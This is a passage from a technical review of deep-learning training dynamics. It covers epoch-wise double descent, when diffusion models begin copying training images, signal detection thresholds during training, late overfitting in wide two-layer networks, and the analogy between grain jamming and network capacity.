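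Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reduced the problem to two quantities. They studied a linear "student" model that learns from labels produced by a linear "teacher". The student sees some of the teacher's inputs at full strength and the rest much more weakly. With noiseless test labels, its error is

error = ½ (1 + Q − 2R)

where R measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's, and Q measures how large the student's weights are. Overfitting to the fast features raises Q without a matching gain in R. Learning the slow features then raises R. The ratio κ between the two strengths controls the delay. At κ = 100,000 the student practically never learns the slow features, so the error rises and stays high. At smaller ratios it comes down again.

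They compared this with wide ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, averaging over 50 random seeds. In both the linear model and the networks, weak weight decay gave a double descent and intermediate weight decay gave a single U-shaped curve. Learning slow features takes large weights, which weight decay discourages, so a moderate penalty can make a temporary rise in error permanent. The match was only qualitative. They plotted the linear model at κ = 100 and did not derive that value from the images or the network. R is also impossible to measure on a real task, because nobody knows the teacher's weights.

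Linear models of this kind remain the standard explanation. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (October 2026) cites a linear teacher-student model as the theory of epoch-wise double descent.

### Do real networks have fast and slow parts?

The best evidence that differences in learning speed cause the bump in test error comes from experiments that change those speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. They computed the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights, at the random initial weights. The largest singular values, which correspond to what the network learns fastest, belonged mostly to the final layer. When they gave that layer a smaller step size, the bump disappeared and the lowest test error fell. In a ResNet18, smaller steps in the later half of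 the layers also removed the bump.

Stephenson and Lee removed the bump for a ResNet18 by reducing its training images to their 100 largest principal components, which are the directions in which the images vary most and together hold 90% of the variance. However, the test error was higher because the missing detail was informative. In experiments with up to 40% wrong labels, their other method, replacing the final layer's weights as described earlier, removed the bump without raising the test error.

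The two groups disagree about which part of the network is slow. Heckel and Yilmaz think the final layers learn faster. Stephenson and Lee argue that the early layers settle quickly while the final ones go on learning and memorise the noise. Both remedies worked, so the mismatch in speed probably matters, but a forecaster would need to know in advance which layers learn more slowly. Chou and colleagues' measurements support Heckel and Yilmaz's view, at least for grokking, because the last layer fitted the training data before the internal representation was good enough to generalise.

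Imbalanced data may also create slow features. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* suggests this as a possible reason the bump appeared only with unbalanced classes, but does not test it by measuring the features' speeds.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) doubt that differences in speed fully explain the rise and fall in error. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. A seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images until about epoch 100. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. A five-layer and a three-layer network eventually fitted the wrong labels equally well, but neither had a second descent in a million epochs.

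Kubo and colleagues argue that learning speeds cannot explain why a network predicts well after fitting so many wrong labels. They found that the seven-layer network processed correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class in increasingly different ways. But the five-layer network did so to a similar degree, so this separation is not enough to produce a second descent either.

Some networks fit wrong labels with almost no rise in test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, 20% of which showed cars with random labels. Test error in smaller or shallower networks eventually rose as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after memorising every car, and their error hardly rose in 1,500 epochs. The result held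 when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead. This is hard to reconcile with the large temporary rises in error that others saw in ResNet18s at similar noise levels, and the share of wrong labels therefore cannot by itself predict whether a run will go through a period of higher error.

They did find an exact criterion for kernel methods, which amount to linear regression on a fixed set of features. The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the shared rule, and a nonlinear part of strength μ⋆, which can store individual labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, test error eventually rises only when

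μ₁/μ⋆ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The right-hand side is about 1.03 for 10% random labels and 0.83 for 20%, regardless of the amount of data. For a kernel, the criterion forecasts in advance whether the error will rise late in the run. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not know how deep networks come to behave like kernels on the favourable side of the boundary, so nobody can yet apply the criterion to a network before training it.

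### What would a developer need to know?

To predict when the error will peak, a developer needs the learning speed, the signal and the noise in each important direction. In linear regression, all three are available before training. The inputs and the learning rate determine the speeds, the training labels give an estimate of the signal, and rechecking a sample of labels gives an estimate of the noise. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) likewise computes the best stopping time in a linear model with fast and slow directions when the signal strength and the input covariance are known.

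A real network changes its features as it learns, so the speeds change too. Optimisers such as Adam also adjust the step size for each weight, so time and steps are no longer simply related. None of the works discussed here calculates when the error will peak in a real network before training it. Heckel and Yilmaz come closest, since they used the Jacobian, which is available at the start, to identify the layer to slow down. But they had no theory for their convolutional networks. Their theorem for two-layer networks gives only an upper limit on the error, and it requires a width that grows as the tenth power of the number of examples.

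Timings from other experiments are a poor guide because they vary widely. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), multilayer perceptrons reached their best test accuracy between epochs 3 and 6, before they began to memorise wrong labels. Kubo and colleagues also used fully connected networks but trained them with a very small learning rate, and these networks began to fit wrong labels only after 100 to 300 epochs.

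The end of a bad stretch is also harder to predict than its beginning. If the slow group in the worked example learns at half the assumed speed, the peak moves only from t = 3.9 to 4.6. But the error falls back to the level of its first minimum at 19.7 instead of 10.5, and reaches its second minimum at 480 instead of 240. A short trial run could measure the fast group well enough to predict when the peak comes, but it would reveal little about the slow group, which has lowered the error by less than 0.08 by then.

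## How long does the good stretch last before memorisation sets in?

Some training runs reverse the pattern of double descent. The model performs well for a while, then gets worse and does not recover. A developer wants to know when the good stretch begins and ends. Three recent theories give formulas for both times in simple models, and the one for diffusion models has also led to a successful forecast for a real network.

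### Diffusion models and copying

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In training, the developer adds random noise to real images and the network learns to estimate that noise. This amounts to learning the score, which gives, for any noisy image, the direction in which images become more probable.

The training set contains only n images, so a diffusion model that fully minimises its training loss learns a score that leads back to exactly those images, and it generates only copies of them. Marion and Wu (2026) stress in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that this differs from classification and regression, where a network can fit every training example and still predict well.

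Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when copying starts. They used SGD to train networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces from CelebA. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples.

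At their standard width, W = 32, FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of images. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training image. Both times were inversely proportional to the width, so in steps

good samples from ≈ 3,000,000 / W

copies from ≈ 10,000 × n / W

| Training images n | Width W | Good samples from step | Copies from step |
|---|---|---|---|
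| 333 | 32 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 32,768 | 32 | 100,000 | 9,800,000 |

The window closes at about 333 images, whatever the width. A run with 1,024 images fits the formula. Its checkpoint at 190,000 steps produced no copies, while at 1.62 million steps 47% of its images were copies. The value for 32,768 images is an extrapolation. Bonnaire and colleagues trained a network on that many images for 11 million steps, and its test loss was still close to its training loss. It may have too few parameters to store so many faces, in which case no amount of training would make it copy them.

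### Two times from one spectrum

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues solved a random-feature model with p features that learns the score of random d-dimensional data. Only the last layer trains, so each direction again has a learning time inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. The relevant matrix is the covariance matrix of the features over the noisy training data. When p is larger than n and both are much larger than d, its eigenvalues form three groups:

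- d large eigenvalues, of order p/d, depend on the source of the data but not on n. The network learns the true score through these directions.
- n smaller eigenvalues lie between s² + v²(1 − √(p/n))² and s² + v²(1 + √(p/n))², where s² and v² depend on the activation function and the amount of added noise. Through these directions the network learns its particular training examples.
- The remaining eigenvalues all equal s², and their directions affect neither training nor test loss.

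The limits of the middle group are those of the Marchenko-Pastur law with γ = p/n, stretched and shifted. In suitable units, the time to learn a direction is p/d divided by Δ times its eigenvalue, where Δ is the variance of the added noise. For the large eigenvalues this time does not depend on n. For the middle group, when p is much larger than n, the smallest eigenvalue is about v²p/n, so

memorisation time ≈ (p/d) / (Δv²p/n) = n / (dΔv²)

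The number of features cancels, leaving a time proportional to n. The formula therefore does not explain the inverse dependence on width, which was found experimentally in these networks.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) derived the same dependence on n for a wide class of kernel methods. Each image contributes only 1/n of the average loss, so any single image influences training less as the dataset grows. Their argument gives only a lower limit on the memorisation time. In simulations, small networks followed the predicted scaling even when their features changed during training.

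They also tested whether the network learns something general before it copies. They trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and generated images from the same starting noise. The two models produced nearly identical faces until memorisation began. After that, each model's images became more like its own training set.

### Is repetition the cause?

At 300 steps per image and a batch size of 512, the network sees each face about 150,000 times, with fresh noise each time, before it copies any. Copying starts later on larger datasets, and the smaller number of repetitions per image cannot alone explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 images and used the whole dataset at every step, so that after any given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The number of steps before copying began was still proportional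 to n.

Other experiments give conflicting results on the effect of batch size. Marion and Wu used batches of 16 to 128 CIFAR-10 images and found that doubling the batch halved the number of steps before memorisation, as expected if memorisation depends on how often each image is repeated. Favero and colleagues found almost no change in the number of steps between small batches and the full dataset. Marion and Wu's use of the Adam optimiser may account for the difference, but nobody has tested this directly. All three groups agree that the time grows in proportion to n when the batch size is fixed. A developer who calibrates the law on small runs should therefore use the same batch size and optimiser as in the planned run.

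### A forecast from smaller runs

Favero and colleagues did this calibration for a diffusion model with about half a billion parameters. They defined the start of memorisation as the step where the gap between test and training loss passes a fixed threshold. From runs with at most 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, they predicted this step for 16,384 images and missed the measured value by 12%. This is an advance forecast of when a real network will start to memorise, though for only one target size. They also found the proportional law in a text diffusion model and in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which they fine-tuned on small sets of captioned pictures.

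The number of steps per image does not carry over between set-ups. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion models on artificial binary images and found that memorisation began at about

35 × n^1.14

steps, or about 110 steps per image at n = 4,096. The exponent matters too. With sixteen times as much data, this formula gives 24 times as many steps, so a strictly proportional forecast would come too early, which is the safer mistake. Image classifiers err the other way. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), the number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy follows a + b/n, and it falls as the dataset grows. A proportional forecast from a small dataset would then put memorisation too late.

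A single starting time also hides differences between images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models reproduce common kinds of example earlier than rare ones, even when no example occurs twice. Marion and Wu regard the question of why large diffusion models do not memorise as largely resolved, because the law predicts that memorisation would take more training than is realistic. That seems right for most images, but earlier studies cited by Bonnaire and colleagues recovered training images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E. A forecast of the average does not predict when a model will first copy a training image, which is what matters for privacy or copyright.

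### The start of the window

Models trained on faces began producing good samples after the same number of steps for every dataset size. Wang and colleagues instead chose a task whose difficulty they could adjust. They divided each 36-pixel binary image into groups of G pixels, each of which had to contain an even number of dark pixels. The models learned this rule after about 1,000 steps for G = 2, 10,000 for G = 3 and 100,000 for G = 4. The start of memorisation hardly depended on G.

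A harder rule therefore delays the start of the window, and can eliminate the window. With 1,024 or 2,048 images, the models memorised before they could learn the rule for G = 6, but with 4,096 or more they learned it. No model learned a rule with G of 9 or above within a million steps. GPT-type language models also showed a start and an end to the window, though at different times. Nobody knows the equivalent of G for natural data, so a developer can forecast the end of the window from small runs more easily than the start.

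Sample quality can also worsen temporarily before memorisation sets in. Marion and Wu had expected from the theory that FID would fall steadily until memorisation. Instead it fell, rose and fell again during training, whether they compared the samples with training or test images. They suspected that the network learns coarse and fine detail at different speeds, but they found no such pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They did not see the rise in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection. No existing theory predicts this temporary rise, and it does not show up in the training loss.

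### A signal that appears and disappears

The theory of Coeurdoux and colleagues concerns a signal in the weights of a linear network. It builds on the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, which describes what happens when a signal is added to a large symmetric matrix of pure noise. The noise is scaled so that its eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2, and the signal θvvᵀ has strength θ in a single direction v. If θ is below 1, the largest eigenvalue stays at 2 and its eigenvector is almost unrelated to v. If θ is above 1, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to θ + 1/θ, and the squared overlap between its eigenvector and v is 1 − 1/θ². At θ = 2, the eigenvalue is 2.5 and the squared overlap is 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

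During training both the signal and the noise in the weights change, so the threshold moves. Coeurdoux and colleagues start from random weights and train a square matrix to imitate the rule θvvᵀ from noisy outputs. They then add the matrix to its transpose and look for an eigenvalue outside the noise. If all input directions are equally strong and there are c examples per input, the signal is visible at time t when θ exceeds

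√( 1/(2c) + 1/(eᵗ − 1)² )

This threshold only falls, so a signal that has become visible stays visible.

Now suppose that half of the input directions are ten times weaker than the others. The network learns them a hundred times more slowly, and in the end the noise it fits there is ten times larger. Solving the equations of Coeurdoux and colleagues for one example per input gives roughly these thresholds:

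| Time t | Weakest visible signal θ |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 4.1 |
| 150 | 5.9 |
| unlimited | 6.5 |

The detection threshold falls as the rule appears in the fast directions, then rises as noise builds up in the slow ones. A signal with θ = 6 becomes detectable at t₁ ≈ 0.3 and undetectable again at t₂ ≈ 160. Signals below 1.69 are never detectable, and those above about 6.5 become detectable and remain so. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that there are these three regimes, but they have not proved that the threshold curve has only one minimum. Scarce data make detection much harder. With one example per hundred inputs, the lowest threshold rises from 1.69 to about 41.

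Within the window, the best time to stop for recovering the signal is when the separated eigenvector overlaps most with v. In their calculations, this time always fell strictly between t₁ and t₂. They have not yet worked out how the overlap relates to test error, so the best time to stop for prediction may be different.

The effect does not depend on exactly two speeds. In simulations whose input strengths followed a power law, signals with θ = 2 and 3 appeared and then disappeared, while θ = 10 persisted. The effect also appeared in a two-layer network with tanh activations. At θ = 15, eigenvalues separated in both layers at about t = 0.5 and had returned to the noise by t = 20. In a small self-attention model (attention is how transformers combine information from different positions), the value matrix behaved the same way. The key matrix also developed separate eigenvalues, but their eigenvectors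 were unrelated to v, so even in this simple case an eigenvalue outside the noise does not prove that the network has learned the rule.

A developer could compute the threshold curve in advance from the inputs and the noise level. Finding t₁, t₂ and the best stopping time also requires θ, the strength of the signal that the developer is training the network to find. A developer who doesn't know θ can still stop safely when the curve is lowest, about t = 5 in the example, because every signal that ever becomes visible is visible then. For a strong signal, though, this may not be the best time to stop.

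### Why wide networks overfit late

The previous two calculations cover training for a single layer or a linear map. Montanari and Urbani (2025) train both layers of a network in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. The network averages the outputs of m hidden units, each multiplied by a second-layer weight. Each label is a function of the input's component along one hidden direction, plus noise. They keep the number of examples proportional to the number of first-layer weights, so wider networks get more data.

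They used dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the training of a very large network with a few equations for averages over time. To simplify the equations, they approximated the network's errors by Gaussian random functions. If the second-layer weights start at an ordinary size that does not grow with m, training goes through these regimes:

| Time | Training error | Test error | Typical second-layer weight |
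|---|---|---|---|
| of order 1 | falls | falls with it | of order 1 |
| between 1 and m | falls slowly | roughly constant | growing, but far below √m |
| of order m and later | falls to zero | rises | of order √m |

Memorisation is delayed because the second-layer weights grow slowly. An older theorem by Bartlett implies that the network cannot fit noise until these weights reach a size of order √m. After the early phase they grow at a rate of about 1/m, so little changes until t is of order m. Once they become large, the first layer turns away from the hidden direction it had learned, and test error rises to that of a kernel method that never learned the direction. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

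The starting weights determine whether the network has a good stretch worth keeping. If the second-layer weights start at order √m, the network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the rule and then stops improving on test data. If they start above a certain threshold, it goes on to fit all the noise by a time of order 1.

In experiments with 200 inputs, the weights and errors of real two-layer networks trained with SGD closely matched the predictions. Montanari and Urbani have proved a weaker result, which bounds the gap between test and training error at time t by a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m. Here m is the number of hidden units, a₀ is the initial size of the second-layer weights, and a₁ limits how fast they grow. This bound rules out overfitting only until t is of order m^(1/4). For 10,000 hidden units, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas the approximate theory predicts overfitting at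 a time of order 10,000.

Their conclusion that larger models overfit later is compatible with the CelebA experiments, in which wider networks copied sooner, because Bonnaire and colleagues held the number of images, n, fixed when they compared widths. The number of parameters in their networks is proportional to W², where W is the width. If n grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the copying time n/W would grow in proportion to W, so wider networks would start copying later there too.

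### What a developer could use beforehand

The diffusion law is the only one of the three that a developer could use now to set a stopping time for a real network. The developer would have to estimate one constant and perhaps an exponent, which small runs can provide with moderate compute. If memorisation time is proportional to n, reaching memorisation in trial runs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 images takes about 22% as many steps in total as reaching it in one run with 16,384 images. The developer should then stop well before the predicted step, to allow for forecast error and for images that the model copies early.

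For two-layer networks, a developer could in principle do the same by measuring when narrow networks overfit and scaling that time up with m. Montanari and Urbani have not tested such a forecast on real data, and their numerical solutions do not show exactly how the onset grows with width. Converting to steps also needs care, because their unit of time assumes a learning rate proportional to m. Their theory may be more useful during a run, since the gap between test and training error depends on the size of the second-layer weights relative to √m, a ratio that a developer can measure without test data. This ratio could serve as an early warning, but nobody has yet measured its lead time or how often it would give a false alarm.

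## What does the jamming of grains explain about neural networks?

In linear regression, error peaks when there are as many parameters as examples, because each training label gives one equation for the weights. Classification is less demanding, because a network that sorts digits into odd and even only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. Each label then gives an inequality instead of an equation, so the threshold need not lie at one parameter per example. Physicists have studied this problem by comparing it with how grains pack together.

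### From grains to training examples

Loose sand flows, but at a high enough density sand holds its shape. Physicists call the change the jamming transition. They often model the grains as soft spheres that repel each other only when they overlap, with energy

U = ½ × (sum of the squared overlaps)

At low density, the spheres can move apart until none overlap, and the energy is zero. Above a critical density, at which randomly packed spheres fill about 64% of the volume, some overlaps always remain, so the energy is positive and the packing is rigid.

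Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, applied this model to deep networks. They used the hinge loss, which stops penalising an example once the network classifies it correctly by a fixed margin. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the network's output is f, the example falls short by

Δ = margin − y × f

The loss is the sum of ½Δ² over the examples with positive Δ, divided by the total number of examples. Apart from that division, it has the same form as the energy of the spheres.

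| Packed grains | Neural network |
|---|---|
| positions of the grains (degrees of freedom) | parameters, N |
| a pair of grains that must not overlap | a training example that must meet the margin |
| energy | training loss |
| density | examples per parameter, n/N |
| pairs in contact | unsatisfied examples |

The network may still classify an unsatisfied example correctly, but by too small a margin. The hinge loss is unusual in modern practice but does not seem to reduce accuracy. A strong CIFAR-10 classifier trained with it had error rates between 3.6% and 3.8% in three runs, compared with 3.7% for the usual cross-entropy loss.

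### The perceptron

The simplest network with a jamming transition is the perceptron, which has a single layer and classifies by the sign of a weighted sum. *The simplest model of jamming* (Franz and Parisi, 2015) treats its N weights as the position of one particle on an N-dimensional sphere. Each training example is an obstacle that blocks part of the sphere. As examples accumulate, the allowed region shrinks, and jamming occurs when only a point remains.

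If the inputs and labels are random and the margin κ is at least zero, this happens when the number of examples per weight reaches

α = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. At κ = 0 this gives α = 2, so a perceptron can fit random labels on twice as many examples as it has weights. At κ = 0.5 it can fit only 0.96 examples per weight.

A negative margin lets the perceptron misclassify examples by a limited amount. The allowed region can then break into separate pieces, and the formula gives only an upper limit, 4.77 at κ = −0.5. Hwang and Ikeda (2019) found the transition near 4.5 in simulations with 256 weights (*Force balance controls the relaxation time of the gradient descent algorithm*).

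The resemblance to grains is closest for negative margins. At the transition, the number of contacts equals the number of weights, just as the number of contacts between jammed spheres equals their degrees of freedom. Weak forces and small gaps also follow the same power laws as in high-dimensional sphere packings. For positive margins, there are fewer contacts than weights and the power laws are absent. An ordinary perceptron classifier therefore shares little with a packing beyond a sharp capacity limit. Deep networks might share more, because their loss can have many separate minima whatever the margin.

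### How many parameters are enough?

For deep networks, Geiger and colleagues derived a limit on the critical parameter count N*, the smallest number of parameters with which training reaches zero loss. Suppose a network is slightly too small, and training has stopped at a minimum with a loss barely above zero. Then k of the n examples are still unsatisfied, each by a tiny amount.

Each of these k examples imposes an equation, Δ = 0, on the N parameters. Independent equations normally have a solution only if they don't outnumber the unknowns, so k is at most N.

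The loss must also curve upwards in every direction, or training would have continued. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this curvature. One part of it comes from the slopes of the network's outputs and is positive in at most k directions. A much smaller part comes from the curvature of the outputs and is negative in some fraction c of the N directions. The minimum is stable only if the positive part outweighs the negative one everywhere, which requires k to be at least cN. As k cannot exceed n, a network with more than n/c parameters has no bad minimum to get stuck in, and

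N* ≤ n/c

For spheres, c is 1, because a sphere that slides sideways past its neighbour always moves away from it. An ellipse can rotate into its neighbour, so c is smaller and ellipses jam with fewer contacts than degrees of freedom. Deep networks resemble ellipses, as Geiger and colleagues measured c ≈ 0.43 with tanh activations, which gives N* ≤ 2.3n. With ReLU, c is 0.5, but kinks in the loss stabilise up to a quarter of the directions, so the limit on N* rises to 4n.

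In experiments with random inputs and labels, ReLU networks of about 8,000 parameters stopped fitting their data at 2.8 to 2.9 examples per parameter. That puts N* at about 0.35n, less than a tenth of the limit. N* was proportional to n and hardly depended on the number of layers. For MNIST digits, N* was much lower and grew more slowly than n, so a developer who scaled it up proportionally from a small image dataset would overestimate N* for a larger one.

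The limit is also hard to use before training, because nobody can yet calculate c for a new architecture and dataset. Geiger and colleagues measured c after training. Their argument that c is 0.5 for ReLU covers only random data and is not a full proof.

The number of unsatisfied examples jumps at the transition, from zero to about 0.75 per parameter for random data and 0.5 for digits. The number of misclassified examples rises smoothly from zero, so training accuracy alone would show no abrupt change as the dataset grows past the transition.

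The jump also determines the spectrum of the Hessian's main part. With 0.75 unsatisfied examples per parameter, a quarter of its eigenvalues are zero, so the loss is almost flat in a quarter of all directions. A gap separates the zero eigenvalues from a continuous band of positive ones, again as for ellipses. Around the same time, Franz, Hwang and Urbani found sphere-like transitions in some shallow networks, and Geiger and colleagues did not explain the difference.

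### The peak in test error

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, measured test error on the digits for networks with five hidden layers. As they added parameters, they saw double descent, with a sharp peak at N*. They repeated this with datasets of three sizes, and the peaks lined up when they divided each network's size by the N* for its dataset. The peak therefore tracks the point where the network becomes able to fit its data, even though that point is far from one parameter per example.

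Taking the lowest test error from each run instead of the final one removed the peak. Early stopping therefore helps most near N*, where networks became considerably worse late in training. Much smaller and much larger networks overfitted only slightly.

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, explained the peak by the size of the network's outputs. The hinge loss demands a margin of 1, but what makes the data hard to fit is the size of the margin relative to the outputs. A network just above N* can achieve only a small relative margin, so training has to make the outputs very large. If the achievable relative margin grows in proportion to N − N*, then

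size of the outputs ∝ 1/(N − N*)

A network 1% above N* should have outputs ten times as large as one 10% above it. Measurements on MNIST fitted this law, and the growth became steeper with longer training. Networks that start from different random weights also differ greatly near N*, so the boundary between classes varies a lot between them, which raises the test error.

### Why larger networks and averages do better

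The same work also explains why the error keeps falling beyond N*. In a very wide network, the neural tangent kernel determines the course of training. This kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. It is a sum over the units in each layer, so by the central limit theorem its random variation shrinks as one over the square root of the width. The number of parameters grows as the square of the width, which gives

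variation in the outputs ∝ N^(−1/4)

Small random shifts of the class boundary raise the average test error in proportion to the square of their size, because the first-order effects of opposite shifts cancel. The excess error should therefore fall as N^(−1/2). With sixteen times as many parameters, the outputs vary half as much and the excess error is a quarter as large. On this account, the second descent happens because larger networks are less affected by their random starting weights.

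The exponents come from a scaling argument, and the data support them only roughly. When Geiger and colleagues let the exponents vary in their fits, they got −0.28 instead of −1/4 and −0.42 instead of −1/2. For MNIST, their formula for the excess error is

6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4)

At 10,000 parameters, the second term cancels about three quarters of the first, and at a million it still cancels about a quarter. A forecast that uses only the N^(−1/2) law would therefore be wrong for networks of these sizes.

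If random starting weights cause the excess error, averaging the outputs of several networks should remove it. Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks of each size from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. On MNIST, the test error of the average was nearly constant above N*, with no second descent. On CIFAR-10, they used convolutional networks with 2 to 2,048 filters per layer, and the transition came just below 28 filters. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters reached about 67 to 72% accuracy, and the best single networks, with 1,280 filters, reached 77.5%. The average of 20 networks with 64 filters reached 80.7%, although those 20 networks together have only about a twentieth as many weights as one network with 1,280 filters.

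Averaging is less useful very close to N*, where the networks differ too much. It also cannot remove errors that all the networks share. In linear regression, every run that starts from zero reaches the same weights, so averaging the runs changes nothing and the peak caused by noisy labels remains. This agrees with what d'Ascoli and colleagues found, that averaging reduced the nonlinear peak much more than the linear one. Geiger and colleagues didn't add label noise, so their results don't show how well averaging would work on badly labelled data.

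### Does the analogy hold for cross-entropy?

Most classifiers and language models train with cross-entropy, which penalises an example slightly even when the network classifies it correctly and confidently. The loss can reach zero only if the weights grow without limit. In the analogy, the penalty acts like a force at any distance, so the grains never come to rest.

Networks trained with cross-entropy still have a size, N*, above which they classify every training example correctly, but its measured value depends on the length of training. In Geiger and colleagues' experiments on random data, short runs never fitted the larger datasets. After a million steps, N* was again proportional to n and close to its value for the hinge loss. They expect the outputs of every network above N* to keep growing indefinitely, but only logarithmically with time, so a run of ordinary length should show a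 blurred peak.

The sharp transition is easily lost, even with the hinge loss. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) point out in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* that early stopping, the randomness of SGD and weight decay each prevent the outputs from diverging. Most real training runs use at least one of these. The jamming transition is therefore best understood as an idealised limit that helps explain the smoother peaks in ordinary networks.

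### Does jamming say when a run will go wrong?

The number of examples per parameter controls jamming, and it does not change during a run. The theory can therefore identify the sizes at which late training is likely to do harm, but not the step at which the harm begins.

Longer training lowers the measured N*, just as it raises effective model complexity. A network of fixed size crosses the boundary when N* falls to its size. A formula for N* as a function of training time would let us predict when this happens, but Geiger and colleagues have only measured the shift in N*.

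Predicting where the jamming transition occurs has been difficult even for spheres. *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions* (2022) applies dynamical mean-field theory to gradient descent on packed spheres. The equations did not yield the transition's location because the number of contacts after unlimited time was too hard to evaluate.

Fitting also becomes very slow near the boundary. Hwang and Ikeda found that the time a perceptron needs to settle peaks sharply at the transition and is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the unsatisfied examples were unrelated to one another, the Marchenko-Pastur law would apply, and this eigenvalue would shrink as the square of 1 − z, where z is the number of contacts per weight. It shrank with a power of about 2.55 instead, so when 1 − z falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the time grows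 about 350-fold rather than 100-fold.

The law still described the rest of the spectrum well. It failed for the one eigenvalue that set the timing because the forces from the contacts must balance at the transition, which makes the examples depend on one another. Hwang and Ikeda conclude that their result casts serious doubt on stability analyses that use random matrices with independent entries. A good fit to most of a spectrum therefore does not guarantee an accurate forecast of when a shift will happen.

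Estimating the threshold from a network's initial features can work for some very wide networks, but it also becomes unreliable close to the boundary, where the estimate matters most. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart explain that near N* the outputs must become so large that the features always change substantially during training.

### What became of the avalanches?

Compressed grains rearrange in bursts that physicists call avalanches. For spheres, theory links these avalanches to two power laws at the jamming transition. The number of contacts with a weak force F is proportional to F^0.423, and the number of pairs of spheres separated by a small gap g is proportional to g^(−0.413).

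Geiger and colleagues found similar power laws for unsatisfied and satisfied examples in deep ReLU networks, with exponents of about 0.3 and −0.2. They suggested that learning near the transition may also proceed in avalanches, in which the set of fitted examples changes abruptly, and said they would study this in a later paper. If learning does proceed this way, a checkpoint could differ noticeably from one saved shortly before.

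The evidence was indirect, because they measured the distributions at the end of training and did not observe bursts. The exponents also do not satisfy the relation for spheres, where a force exponent of θ gives a gap exponent of −1/(2 + θ), or about −0.43 for θ = 0.3. No theory explains the values for deep networks, so the argument for avalanches in spheres does not carry over directly.

In the closest follow-up, *Surfing on minima of isostatic landscapes*, Franz, Sclocchi and Urbani (2020) studied a perceptron with a hinge loss that grows linearly with the shortfall, and repeatedly destabilised its minima. The sizes of the resulting rearrangements followed a power law, so there were avalanches, but they came from disturbing a perceptron that had already settled. No published study appears to have measured such bursts while a deep network was learning.

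More recent papers on avalanches in neural networks mostly use the word in a different sense, for cascades of activity. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), these cascades occur as a signal passes through the layers. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tracks cascades of active units over training. In the smallest network, cascade sizes followed a power law at the epoch when the network performed best, but larger networks did not approach such a state.

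### Recent work on jamming and learning

Little work from 2025 and 2026 seems to test jamming in realistic networks. Most papers on jamming from those years refine the theory of simple models. *A Jammed Parisi Ansatz* (2025) gives a new way to calculate the perceptron's threshold and the probability that a particular set of random examples can be fitted. *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2025) cites an exact calculation, also from 2025, of the threshold for infinitely wide two-layer networks.

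In *Absorbing state dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Zhang and Martiniani (2024) use a different analogy, in which each grain represents a class of input, such as cats or dogs. Each class occupies a region in the space of the network's internal responses, and the network learns to tell classes apart by moving these regions until they no longer overlap. They consider this more direct than a packing analogy based on the weights, which they call "more tentative". In simulations of spheres in three dimensions, an SGD-like rule could no longer remove all overlaps once the density reached about 64%, the same density as for random packings. They have not shown that a trained network has a corresponding limit.

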